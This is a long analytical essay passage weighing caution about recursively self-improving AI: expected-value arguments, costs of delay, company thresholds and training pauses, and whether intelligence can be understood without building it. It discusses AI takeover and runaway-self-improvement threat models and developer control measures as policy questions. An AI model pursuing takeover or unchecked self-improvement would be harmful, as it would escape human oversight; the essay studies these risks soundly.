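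Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory has an implausible implication in cases like this. A "reckless" theory implies that the whole series of trades is worth making, while a "timid" one implies that some trade should be refused even though it offers an arbitrarily large gain for a minute extra risk. The only alternative is to hold that each trade is an improvement but the last position is no better than the first.

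Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) defends recklessness as the least bad of these. One of his arguments is that if extra value counts for less when the universe already contains a lot of it, whether to take a long shot today could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect.

On the most natural timid theory, the value of the future has an upper limit. Suppose that limit is 8 trillion lives, a thousand times the number of people now alive. In the earlier example, caution is then worthwhile if p exceeds 1 in 40,000. That threshold is still low, but someone could in principle find enough evidence to put p below it.

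Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, gives the more practical reply that it is hard to find a theory that condemns work to reduce existential risk without also condemning voting, wearing a seat belt or building safer nuclear reactors, all of which rarely make a difference on any one occasion. He also warns that it would be naive to insist on putting existential risk first even if the chance of preventing extinction were one in a quadrillion.

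The seat-belt comparison only supports people who think the chance that bootstrapping is possible is about as large as the chance of the harms that ordinary precautions guard against. Someone who puts it at 10% can justify some caution without appealing to 10⁵² lives. The argument is much closer to Pascal's wager if the chance is one in a quadrillion and the case for caution depends on those lives.

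### Whether so many lives are really at stake

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad disputes the number of lives at stake. He considers a world in which the risk of extinction, r, is the same every century. If humanity survives this century's risk, it can expect 1/r centuries in all, counting the present one. If r is 20%, that is five centuries. With about 10 billion lives in each, some 50 billion lives are at stake, and the break-even probability in the earlier example is 0.4%.

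In his model, removing this century's risk altogether raises the chance of survival by r, and survival is worth 1/r centuries, so the gain is always exactly one century, whether r is 1% or 50%. If the danger continues, the people saved will probably not have a long future, so reducing this century's risk does not have the astronomical value that people who think the present is very dangerous often assign to it.

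To get 10¹⁶ lives on Earth, humanity would have to survive for 10 million centuries, so the risk would have to fall to around one in 10 million per century. Believers in astronomical value usually hold that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will drop and stay low. Some expect well-controlled superintelligence to bring this about by protecting humanity from every other threat. Thorstad thinks this needs much more argument than it usually gets.

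His criticism works against anyone who simply assumes a long future. But it doesn't make evidence about bootstrapping important again for someone willing to multiply small probabilities by huge numbers. If the time-of-perils view has even a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and would lead to 10⁵² lives, the expected number of lives at stake is still 10⁴⁶. Rejecting that result also requires an objection to fanaticism.

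### When caution changes the long-term future too

A different objection applies even to a fanatic. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that following Maxipok can lead to harmful policies because it doesn't account for how good the future will be if humanity survives. In their example, small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make civilisation permanently 5% worse. Under Maxipok, the government is the better option. But if survival without the government is worth 100 units and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it.

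MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of any action into two parts. With P for the probability of avoiding catastrophe, K for the average value of the future if people do avoid it, b for doing nothing special and x for the action:

effect of x = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, here +1. The second is the change in the quality of a surviving future, here −5. Both parts are proportional to the size of the future, so the verdict is the same whether the 100 units stand for 10¹⁰ lives or 10⁵².

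This matters for AI because a worldwide ban on self-improving systems might need a similar government to enforce it. Suppose a ban lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points if bootstrapping is possible, but enforcing it makes every later century 1% worse. The ban is then worth having only if p, the probability that bootstrapping is possible, is above roughly 20%. The 10⁵² lives multiply both the ban's benefit and its harm, so they cancel, and the decision again depends on the evidence about self-improvement.

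The same thing happens if caution might backfire, for example if a slowdown lets a more reckless developer take the lead. If caution has a probability q of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, it helps only when p is greater than q. Someone who treats a one-in-a-billion chance of bootstrapping as decisive has to show that the chance of backfiring is even smaller, and nobody can estimate either so precisely. The astronomical number therefore makes evidence irrelevant only if caution's only lasting effect is to make a catastrophe less likely.

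Maxipok would be safe to follow if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or almost worthless. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and attribute it to Bostrom, who has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would improve until they were close to the best possible. They reply that a permanent dictator might learn what was morally valuable and not care, or might choose never to find out.

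An upper limit on value protects Maxipok's followers from Pascal's mugger. It would also help to defend Maxipok by supporting Dichotomy, since a wide range of surviving societies might then come close to the limit. MacAskill and Assadi find it attractive that a peaceful, free and happy society of a hundred billion people should count as a large fraction of the best future. They don't think this is enough to establish Dichotomy, partly because different groups may control different shares of the future's resources and use them differently.

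### The costs of delay

Critics of caution are usually concerned with more immediate losses. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could prevent all these deaths, a 59-day delay would result in 10 million deaths, the number assumed in the break-even calculation.

Bostrom has reached very different conclusions about delay, depending on whose lives he counts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that someone who wants to maximise the total number of happy lives should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies will last for billions of years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

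*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. They will all die soon without radically better medicine, so the paper compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, not to Russian roulette. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could give them 1,400 by keeping their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Developing it would then give them slightly more expected years even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone. Under many of the assumptions the paper considers, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

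That pause is worthwhile because safety can improve during it. About 0.8% of living people die each year. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Early research on an unfamiliar system might well reduce the risk by that much, but the tenth year of the same research might reduce it by less.

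The danger and the cures would arrive quickly mainly if intelligence can bootstrap itself. If it can't, delaying self-improvement postpones neither by much. If all the harms and benefits of a delay depend on bootstrapping being possible, the probability p that it is possible multiplies both and doesn't affect which is larger. One can then decide whether to delay by assuming that bootstrapping is possible and asking whether the time would be well spent. This is a better argument for acting as if intelligence can bootstrap than the one based on 10⁵² lives, though it fails for precautions that would do significant harm even if bootstrapping is impossible, such as halting all AI development.

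The losses may also be political. The LessWrong essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues against Bostrom's proposal for greater state power and global surveillance to stop people from inventing civilisation-destroying technology. Its objection is that progress and liberty will nearly always lose if a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh them. This objection has force against open-ended surveillance powers, but much less against measures that a company can take by itself for a few weeks.

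Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), tries to account for both kinds of error in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless.

### Precaution without expected values

All of these calculations need a value for p, and some philosophers think people should be cautious because they don't have one. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner defends choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face alternatives with unacceptable outcomes. The threats must also be realistic, which rules out Pascal's mugger because nobody has a credible account of how he could deliver his magic days.

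Recursive self-improvement probably meets the condition of realism, since parts of the loop already work in experiments. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because a person dying of a disease that advanced AI might cure has a great deal to gain from it and is not guaranteed a tolerable minimum without it.

Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precautionary principles forbid everything. Both regulating and not regulating create risks, so a rule against taking serious risks forbids both. For instance, delaying AI might leave people exposed to pandemics that AI could have prevented.

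In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel requires that a precaution be consistent, which means that the standard used to justify it must not also count against it. Among consistent precautions, people should prefer those with smaller drawbacks. If a plausible mechanism for catastrophe is enough to justify a permanent worldwide ban on AI research, then a plausible route from the ban to catastrophe, such as secret development by a reckless government, is enough to rule out the ban. A short delay to one company's training run is much easier to defend, because it is hard to describe a plausible way for the delay to lead to catastrophe.

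Steel's version avoids paralysis, but it depends on judgements about which mechanisms are plausible, and these judgements largely take the place of probabilities. Sunstein also accepts that special precautions can make sense against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people consider the costs.

The mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates the precautionary view with a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, recalls comparing Amodei's first proposals to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h when the driver ought to stop. After seeing the details, Häggström decided that slowing only to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. The image implies that stopping has no downside, which Amodei disputes. A driver who can't see how far away the edge is gains little from slowing down unless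 the extra time helps to find it. Similarly, a laboratory gains little from delaying a training run if it learns nothing in the meantime.

In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom also argues for precaution on the grounds that ordinary risk management is ineffective against existential risks. People usually learn how dangerous something is from accidents, but an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to try again.

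### What people believe

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The case for caution therefore doesn't have to rest on astronomically large stakes or on a principle that ignores probabilities, as it would if hardly anyone who had studied the matter thought bootstrapping possible.

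Many still doubted that progress would be explosive. In sixteen of the interviews, people based their doubts on technical limits such as a shortage of computing power or data. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong, and sceptics answered that companies which depend on investors have reason to exaggerate.

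The sample probably over-represents people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only 25 agreed to be interviewed. They found some through papers or workshops on self-improvement and others through professional contacts, including a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The proportion who accept that something is possible is also not the probability that it will happen. Even so, given these interviews, it is hard to use expert opinion to defend a p far below 2.5%.

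Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. He expects it to be possible to ask a system to make a better version of itself and leave it to do so alone. Even if that happens, the gains could still shrink with each generation. Forethought roughly estimates a 50% chance that better software alone could keep progress accelerating once AI has automated AI research. Multiplying the two estimates gives about 30%, if one takes both at face value.

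If p is 30% and 8 billion lives are at stake, caution that causes 10 million deaths has to lower the risk by only about 0.4 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. People whose estimates of p are within a factor of two or three of each other may therefore still disagree about caution, because they disagree about how much it would lower the risk.

### What caution has meant in practice

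AI companies have mostly treated a loop as possible rather than certain. They continue development and promise stronger measures if their models reach particular thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assigned to each of them would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI says that if a model reaches "Critical", it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold for a model that could fully automate, at comparable cost, the work of any team at Google that improves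 AI.

OpenAI gives four weeks per model generation as an example of the faster pace. If the company had to observe that pace for three months to be sure of it, about three new generations would already exist. The other test, for a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning but is harder to measure.

Researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues disagreed about whether "red lines", limits that trigger a major response from developers or governments, were a good idea. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion people fear. Another worried that early limits would obstruct useful work and late ones would be useless. Several sceptics preferred compulsory reporting, which lets governments decide later with better information.

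#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic went beyond setting thresholds in November 2026. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and protect its weights from theft. No incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects including alignment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and says that the right choices can make the risks very small.

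Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period to lengthen the time between generations of models that help build their successors. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a calculation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because the delay affects one training run while the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the calculation slightly underestimates the effect.

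A waiting period delays progress more if a company repeats it for every model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, favour limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

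The table compares these delays with the deaths that would occur during them. It uses the extreme assumption that superintelligence would immediately end all death. It also assumes that both this benefit and the danger depend on bootstrapping, so p cancels out. The last column shows how much each delay would have to lower the risk of losing all 8 billion people to save as many lives, in expectation, as would be lost during the delay.

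| Measure | Estimated delay | Deaths in that time | Cut in risk needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days | about 0.4 million | 0.005 points |
| 14-day wait for each model | 37 days | 6 million | 0.08 points |
| 60-day wait for each model | 126 days | 21 million | 0.27 points |
| 15% cap on computing power | 1 year | 62 million | 0.78 points |

The estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they are not independent, and they measure delays to slightly different things. Even so, each delay would need to reduce risk only slightly to be worthwhile. If Anthropic's hundred transferred employees make its next model noticeably safer, the first delay clearly does more good than harm for people now alive.

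It is less clear that such measures are enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Larsen and Dean don't expect even a one-year delay to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

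Others question whether a company will keep to voluntary limits. After an earlier temporary slowdown, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the company's call for a way to slow or pause development was genuine.

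Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that one company pausing alone would mainly change which company was in front. A verified agreement would lower q, the chance that caution backfires by handing the lead to someone more reckless, but training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic notes that countries took decades to build the inspection systems and trust behind earlier arms-control treaties, and it does not think there is that much time.

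## Whether intelligence can be understood without building it

A delay is worth more if people can use it to find out whether intelligence can bootstrap itself. The 2014 participant assumed that people would not learn much more about intelligence without trying to create it. The objector replied that people understood agriculture without making an artificial photosynthetic cell. The objector never spelled out the comparison, but the details can be found in the history of plant science.

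### How people came to understand plants

In the early 1770s the English chemist Joseph Priestley sealed a mouse in a jar, and it died. When he put sprigs of mint in the jar as well, the mouse lived. In *A paradigm of fragile Earth in Priestley's bell jar*, Martin, Thompson and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with a man. They sealed him in a container with 274 plants and air that was only 12.4% oxygen. After 48 hours the plants had raised the oxygen level to 18.1%.

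Jan Ingenhousz showed in 1779 that plants need light to produce oxygen. According to *Photosynthesis research*, scientists had recognised by the 1840s that photosynthesis also needs the green pigment chlorophyll and turns light into chemical energy. The next large step came in the early 1950s, when, according to the Nobel Prize website's profile *Melvin Calvin*, Calvin and his colleagues traced the path of carbon through photosynthesis, mainly in single-celled algae. They gave the algae radioactive carbon dioxide, killed them after a few seconds and looked for the compounds that had become radioactive. Killing the algae sooner revealed compounds from earlier in the process.

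None of these scientists had to make a plant. Imitations still use parts from living things. *Environmental Impact of Synthetic Cell Technology* (2026) describes cell-like droplets that capture carbon dioxide through an artificial series of reactions. The droplets depend on membranes from real plants, and nobody has kept them running for weeks at a time. The synthetic cells in *Let There be Light!* (2026) use light to make chemical fuel, with the help of a protein that microbes use as a light-driven pump.

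Gregor Mendel worked out a basic rule of heredity by crossing pea plants, without seeing or making a gene. Most people at the time thought that offspring blended their parents' traits. When Mendel crossed purple-flowered peas with white-flowered ones, all the offspring had purple flowers. He let these plants fertilise themselves, and in the next generation 705 had purple flowers and 224 had white, a ratio of about three to one. Blending can't explain why the white flowers came back. The ratio makes sense if each plant has two copies of some hereditary unit, passes on one at random, and has white flowers only if both copies are white. A second-generation plant then has a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of inheriting two white copies.

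Mendel was also lucky. *Johann Gregor Mendel* notes that most of the traits he chose lie on separate chromosomes, which kept his results simple, though he could not have known this.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Intelligence, like photosynthesis, already has working examples. Scientists can observe people and animals, teach them, measure what they learn and study the effects of drugs and injuries.

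The comparison is weaker as a case of pure study because people were changing plants long before they understood them. *Merging traditional practices and modern technology through computational plant breeding* dates the start of plant breeding to more than 10,000 years ago. Mendel says in the first sentence of *Experiments in Plant Hybridization* (1865) that his work grew out of attempts to give ornamental plants new colours. Breeding societies in Central Europe helped frame the questions he answered, according to *Principles and biological concepts of heredity before Mendel*. Attempts to make better plants therefore contributed a good deal to the science of heredity, so the objector's example partly supports the participant.

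A second difference is that Calvin's algae contained the whole process he wanted to explain. A human brain contains the whole process of human thought, but people who worry about bootstrapping want to know what happens beyond the human range, where there is nothing to observe. Astronomers can calculate conditions inside stars, which they can't observe directly, from physical laws that physicists have tested on Earth, but nobody has laws of intelligence as reliable as those.

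The participant's wording is also too broad, because it counts reverse engineering as an attempt to create intelligence. By that definition, Calvin was trying to create photosynthesis when he worked out its steps, and the premise is true mainly because almost any detailed study of the brain counts as building. Defining building more narrowly, as making a new system that thinks, fits the participant's argument better, because only a new system could bring the danger they had in mind.

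### Learning by making

Many thinkers have held that people understand best what they make. The philosopher Giambattista Vico argued in 1710 that the ancient Romans used "true" and "made" interchangeably. He thought this reflected a truth about knowledge, that only God can fully know nature, because God made it, but people can understand laws and societies because people made them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico*, he doesn't seem to have limited human knowledge to human creations. The success of astronomy would refute such a limit, because astronomers study planets that people didn't make.

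Dawson (2010), in *From Bricks To Brains*, quotes Vico's view that to know something is "to put together the elements of things". By that standard, the developers of a neural network may know their training program but not the network it produces, because they did not put the weights together themselves.

The best-known version of the idea is "What I cannot create, I do not understand," a sentence on the physicist Richard Feynman's blackboard when he died (photograph in Caltech Archives, *Richard Feynman's blackboard at time of his death*, 1988). Preskill (2018), in *Feynman After 40*, connects it with a small class that Feynman taught in 1987. Feynman described the six-vertex model, which simplifies a crystal to a grid of arrows with two pointing into each crossing and two pointing out, and asked his students to solve it without looking anything up. They made little progress for weeks, until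 he showed them his own solution. They then tried the harder eight-vertex model, which another physicist had already solved, but neither they nor Feynman could solve it.

In that class, creating something meant working out its theory from scratch, which a person can do for a crystal without having one. Feynman also claimed only that he could create whatever he understood. An engineer may understand a bridge well enough to build it before anyone does. Someone could likewise understand intelligence well enough to build a superhuman machine and decide not to.

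The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made a more specific claim, that it is easier to invent a mechanism than to infer one from behaviour. For example, a cart might have a light sensor on each side and a motor for each back wheel. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and more light makes the wheel turn faster. A lamp on the left speeds up the right wheel, so the cart turns left and charges at the lamp. Someone who saw only the behaviour might suppose that the cart was angry. They would have to choose among countless mechanisms that could produce the same movements, whereas the person who built the cart already knows that two wires produce them.

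Dawson gives the real example of female crickets, which find mates by following the males' songs. Biologists thought the crickets needed one mechanism to locate a song and another to recognise it. Barbara Webb and her colleagues built a robot with only four artificial neurons, two for hearing and two for steering. It followed songs, did worse when the researchers changed the rhythm, and could pick one song when several were playing. The robot had no separate recognition mechanism, although biologists had treated this kind of behaviour as evidence of one.

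The robot proved that four neurons are enough, but not that crickets work the same way. Biologists have to study crickets to find that out. The robot was also far less capable than the animal it imitated. If people can learn something about natural minds from models that simple, learning by making need not involve making anything dangerous.

Building can also expose gaps in what people thought they understood. Martin and colleagues recall Biosphere 2, a sealed dome in which eight volunteers tried to live for two years in the early 1990s. Its oxygen level fell from 20.9% to 14.2% in 16 months, and the organisers had to add oxygen. The soil was using up oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide, which the concrete absorbed before the plants could use it. Chemists knew each of these reactions, but the designers hadn't foreseen their combined effect.

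At other times, people build something and still don't understand it. In 2016 biologists made a bacterium with a minimal genome by taking a synthetic genome of 901 genes and removing nearly everything the cell could grow without. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that they could not give a specific function for 149 of the remaining genes, about 31%. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a decade later, biologists still didn't know the functions of about 15% of the cell's protein-coding genes. Mushegian and colleagues predicted functions for roughly a quarter of these by comparing the proteins with known ones from other organisms. Building the cell showed which genes needed explaining, but much of the explanation came from comparisons with natural life.

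### A microprocessor as a test of brain science

Unlike Braitenberg's observer, who sees only behaviour, a neuroscientist can also look inside the brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much that helps. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor, which engineers already understand completely, so that they could check the results against how it actually works.

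The device was the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in an Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 main transistors (tiny switches) were connected, and written a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They had a perfect wiring diagram and could record or disable any transistor, which is more access than any neuroscientist has to a human brain.

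They first copied the study of brain injuries by disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were each necessary for two games, and a further 186 for only one. Those 186 do simple jobs such as adding numbers, and only one game happened to need each of them to start, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that the chip has "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

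Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different parts of the chip showed rhythms like those of a brain, but these were side effects of the computation. A method for tracing influence between regions found some of the real connections and missed others. Another correctly identified the chip's clock signals, but this explained little about how the chip processes information.

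Jonas and Kording conclude that more data alone would not be enough to understand the brain. They acknowledge that a brain is not a processor and that their experiment was limited, since they watched each game only as it started up and never gave the chip any input. They think they would have learned more by having the chip run one simple operation at a time, or by looking for an adding circuit, if they had known that processors contain one.

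Most people who understand processors learned about them from teachers and books, without building one, though the participant could point out that engineers understand the 6502 because engineers designed it. Jonas and Kording also had a working simulation of the chip, and it didn't give them the explanation they wanted. This counts against one of the participant's own examples of learning by building, the emulation of brains in software. A perfect emulation would let scientists do any experiment on the emulated brain, but they would still have to work out how it thinks.

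Jonas and Kording's methods lacked a theory of what to look for. The experiment therefore shows that study without good theory can fail, even with unlimited data, but not that the theory has to come from building.

### Which came first in other technologies

The history of technology includes cases of both kinds.

| Technology | First working example | Main steps in understanding | Which came first |
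| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crop breeding | over 10,000 years ago | Mendel's laws, 1865 | practice |
| Steam engine | Newcomen's pump, 1712 | Carnot's theory, 1824; laws of thermodynamics, about 1850 | practice, by over a century |
| Powered aeroplane | 1903 | Cayley on lift and drag, 1809; modern theory of lift, 1902–1918 | they developed together |
| General-purpose electronic computer | 1945 | Turing's universal machine, 1936 | theory, by nine years |
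| Nuclear reactor | December 1942 | explanation of fission, early 1939 | theory, by almost four years |
| Minimal cell | 2016 | about 15% of its protein-coding genes still unexplained in 2026 | practice |
| Artificial photosynthetic cell | none complete by 2026 | need for light, 1779; path of carbon, 1950s | theory, by about 70 years so far |

Seven well-known examples are enough to rule out a general law that people must build a thing before they can understand it, but not to show how often theory comes first. They also show that people can improve a technology for a long time without understanding it. James Watt made steam engines much more efficient half a century before Sadi Carnot explained what limits their efficiency.

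Carnot's theory applies to every possible heat engine, including those nobody has built, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about minds that don't yet exist. An engine that takes in heat at 100°C and releases it at 20°C can turn at most about 21% of that heat into work, whatever its design. Engineers didn't have to build the best possible engine to find this out, though Carnot did have a century of working engines to study. A comparable theorem about intelligence would show how far bootstrapping could go.

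The nuclear case is the closest to the question of a runaway process. Before building the first reactor, Fermi's team built piles too small to sustain a chain reaction and measured how quickly the neutrons died away, so that they could estimate how large a self-sustaining pile would have to be. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists also asked whether a bomb might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen. They calculated that the burning gas would lose energy faster than the reaction released it.

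They could trust the calculation because they already had good theories of nuclear reactions and radiation. Even so, in 1954 the hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about two and a half times the predicted energy, because their successors had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. There is no comparably good theory of self-improving AI, so predictions about it could be wrong by much more.

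### What people could learn about bootstrapping in advance

#### Formal theory

In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that intelligence can be understood in principle. The brains that once made stone axes later designed nuclear reactors, which suggests that both skills share some common principle. They add that people have already solved part of the problem. For example, programmers understand everything the chess computer Deep Blue did, and mathematicians have worked out what it means for one explanation to be simpler than another.

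One such result comes from Ray Solomonoff, who also devised the loop of ever-faster doublings. Solomonoff induction considers every computer program that would produce the data seen so far, and gives a program that is n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. The method predicts what comes next by averaging the programs' predictions according to these weights. If a 1,000-bit program can describe the process behind a series of yes-or-no events, the expected total of the method's squared errors is at most about 350 over an infinite series. No computer can carry out the method in full, because no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever produce an answer.

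AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, combines these predictions with a rule for choosing the actions that lead to the most expected reward. It is defined as an ideal agent, so it can't improve by its own standard. It also treats the agent as separate from the world, so the agent can't represent the possibility of something changing its program. AIXI therefore describes a kind of limit to intelligence but doesn't show whether a weaker system could bootstrap its way towards that limit.

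The essay *general intelligence is not that definite* rejects the idea that real minds are approximations of AIXI. It argues that a human mathematician finds proofs by using many particular concepts and methods that people have invented, rather than by approximating a search through all possible proofs. It also argues that any system that gets far in mathematics will have to invent new ways of thinking, so understanding only its original design is not enough to understand what it becomes. The essay compares this to knowing a universe's starting conditions and physical laws without understanding the life that develops there.

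It also warns that a complete description of something is not the same as an understanding of it. A cube is easy to describe, but few people can see straight away that its 24 rotations correspond to the 24 ways of rearranging four objects. (The objects are the four long diagonals.)

Yudkowsky and Soares give a partial answer by pointing out that no one can predict where each ember from a burning log will land, but chemists know what fire is and how to control it. It may likewise be possible to work out whether bootstrapping accelerates without predicting its details. Ord did not need to know what the machines would be thinking to prove that a singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero. But applying his theorem requires knowing how the generation times and gains would change, which no one can work out from mathematics alone.

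Theory can also establish limits that apply to any learner, including a superhuman one. Estimating a coin's bias to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 9,600 tosses if tosses are the only evidence. Greater intelligence doesn't reduce that number, although it might help an observer find another source of evidence, such as weighing the coin. The many similar results in learning theory could show which parts of AI research would still need a lot of data or experiments however capable the researcher was.

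#### Natural minds and past research

Humanity is already an example of bootstrapping. *general intelligence is not that definite* describes people as constantly reprogramming themselves by inventing words, writing, textbooks and statistical methods, then using these to invent more. Historians and economists could try to measure how much each tool sped up the invention of the next. People have done this for thousands of years without redesigning the brain, so we can learn more from it about better methods than about better hardware.

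Psychologists could also test Chalmers's proportionality thesis within the human range. If people who are better at designing AI systems produce proportionately better designers, whether by teaching people or building AI systems, that would give the thesis some support. If they don't, the reason may be a limit that wouldn't apply to software, such as the need to teach each person from scratch.

Some of the most useful evidence may already be in AI companies' records. Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much computing power companies use for research, and a few companies' accounts could replace that guess with real figures. Without training a new model, companies could also share data on how fast efficiency is improving, which is the largest source of uncertainty in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

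#### Small loops

Researchers could also study self-improvement at a scale too small to be dangerous, as Fermi studied chain reactions in small piles. For example, they could ask an existing AI model to keep improving the training recipe of a tiny network and record how much work each gain takes. This would directly measure β in the growth equations, which is how quickly ideas get harder to find. In a second experiment, they could have successive versions of the model do the research on a fixed number of chips, to see whether better versions find improvements faster.

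The results would be harder to extrapolate than Fermi's. A neutron behaves the same way in a small pile as in a large one, but a small AI system may be unable to do research that a larger one does easily. If the gains from a small loop faded, bootstrapping might still be possible, because the system may have been below the threshold. A small loop that kept accelerating would be much stronger evidence for bootstrapping, and a reason to stop before trying a larger one. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would help in either case, because a steady trend in the gains is a better guide than a single result.

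None of this could prove what happens far above the human level, but it could change people's estimates of p, the probability that intelligence can bootstrap itself. The decision about caution requires only an estimate of p.

### What waiting could buy

Suppose there is a 5% chance that intelligence can bootstrap itself, in which case building a more capable system would lose 9 units of value. Otherwise, building it would gain 1 unit. The expected value of building now is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. If people instead wait for a study that reveals the answer, and build only if intelligence cannot bootstrap itself, the expected value is 0.95 minus the value lost to the delay. Waiting is therefore better if the delay loses less than 0.45 units.

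An imperfect study can still justify a delay. If it detects a real danger 70% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger, the expected value is 0.72 before subtracting the loss from the delay. The delay is justified if that loss is less than 0.22.

A study is also valuable to people who would otherwise refuse to build. With p at 20%, building now has an expected value of −1, so they would do nothing and get 0. A perfect study would raise their expected value from 0 to 0.8, because they could go ahead if the answer was reassuring.

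These gains disappear if people can learn the answer only by building the system. Delay might still give them time to prepare, but it would only postpone the test. The objector's example therefore weakens the participant's premise but strengthens the case for delay, because people who can learn without building the system can use the extra time to learn.

How long they should wait depends on how fast they learn. In the first example, suppose research has a 5% chance each year of settling the question. Waiting is then better than building now if each year of delay loses less than 0.05 × 0.45, or about 0.02 units. If the chance is only 1% a year, the limit falls to about 0.005 units. It took more than 170 years to get from Ingenhousz's discovery to Calvin's, but less than four from an explanation of fission to a reactor, partly because governments paid large teams to work on it. Even a well-funded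 pause helps only if the answer arrives before someone else builds the system and what people learn along the way doesn't encourage them to build it sooner.

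## How well today's AI systems are understood

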